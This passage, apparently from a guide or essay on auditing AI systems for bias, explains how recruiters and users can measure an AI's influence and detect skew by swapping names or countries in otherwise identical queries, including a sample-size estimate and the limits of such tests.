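A written first judgement provides a record for measuring the AI's influence, even if it does not reduce that influence. People's own impressions are a poor substitute. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two effects were equally large. An employer that keeps each recruiter's first and final scores can calculate how far the software moves the scores, and whether it lowers them more often for some groups than for others.

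### Testing a system by swapping details

A reviewer who cannot see a system's training data can still test the system for skew by changing one detail in a query and comparing the answers. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) did this on a large scale, asking four leading models for advice on negotiating a job offer and varying whether the candidate was a woman or a man. The models recommended lower salary targets for women. They also advised women to give more priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being, and men to give more priority to pay, mobility and promotion. A reviewer who compared only the salary figures would have missed this second difference.

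A recruiter could copy a CV, change "Michael" to "Mehmet" and ask for both scores in separate conversations. Each version needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same query. Large differences may show up quickly, but small ones will not. Suppose the scores for two versions of a CV differ by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average penalty of 0.3 points, about the size that some earlier models imposed on Black men, a recruiter would need roughly

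(2.8 × 3 / 0.3)² ≈ 780 pairs.

A firm could automate a test of that size, but a recruiter who tests only a few CVs could easily conclude that a biased system is fair.

Changing the name also leaves every other clue on the CV unchanged. Software that awards points for unbroken employment would pass this test, because "Michael" and "Michelle" have the same work history on the copied CV. To find such a rule, the recruiter would have to compare how many real applicants from each group get through, or add a career break to an otherwise identical CV, which would require already suspecting the rule.

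Users can check whether general advice assumes a particular country by asking the same question about several countries. Someone planning a wedding menu could ask once without naming a country, then again for India, Nigeria and the United States. If the first answer closely resembles the American one, the model is defaulting to the United States, and the user can adjust by naming the intended country in the question.

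A model's answers about weddings may reasonably differ by country, because weddings do, but the differences may also reflect stereotypes. Similar answers can be misleading too. If every answer is based on the assumption that a couple's wishes should outweigh their parents', the user can't detect that assumption by comparing the answers and may need to ask someone who doesn't share it.

The results also apply only to the model that produced them. Suppliers often replace their models, so a firm should save its paired queries and run them again after each change.
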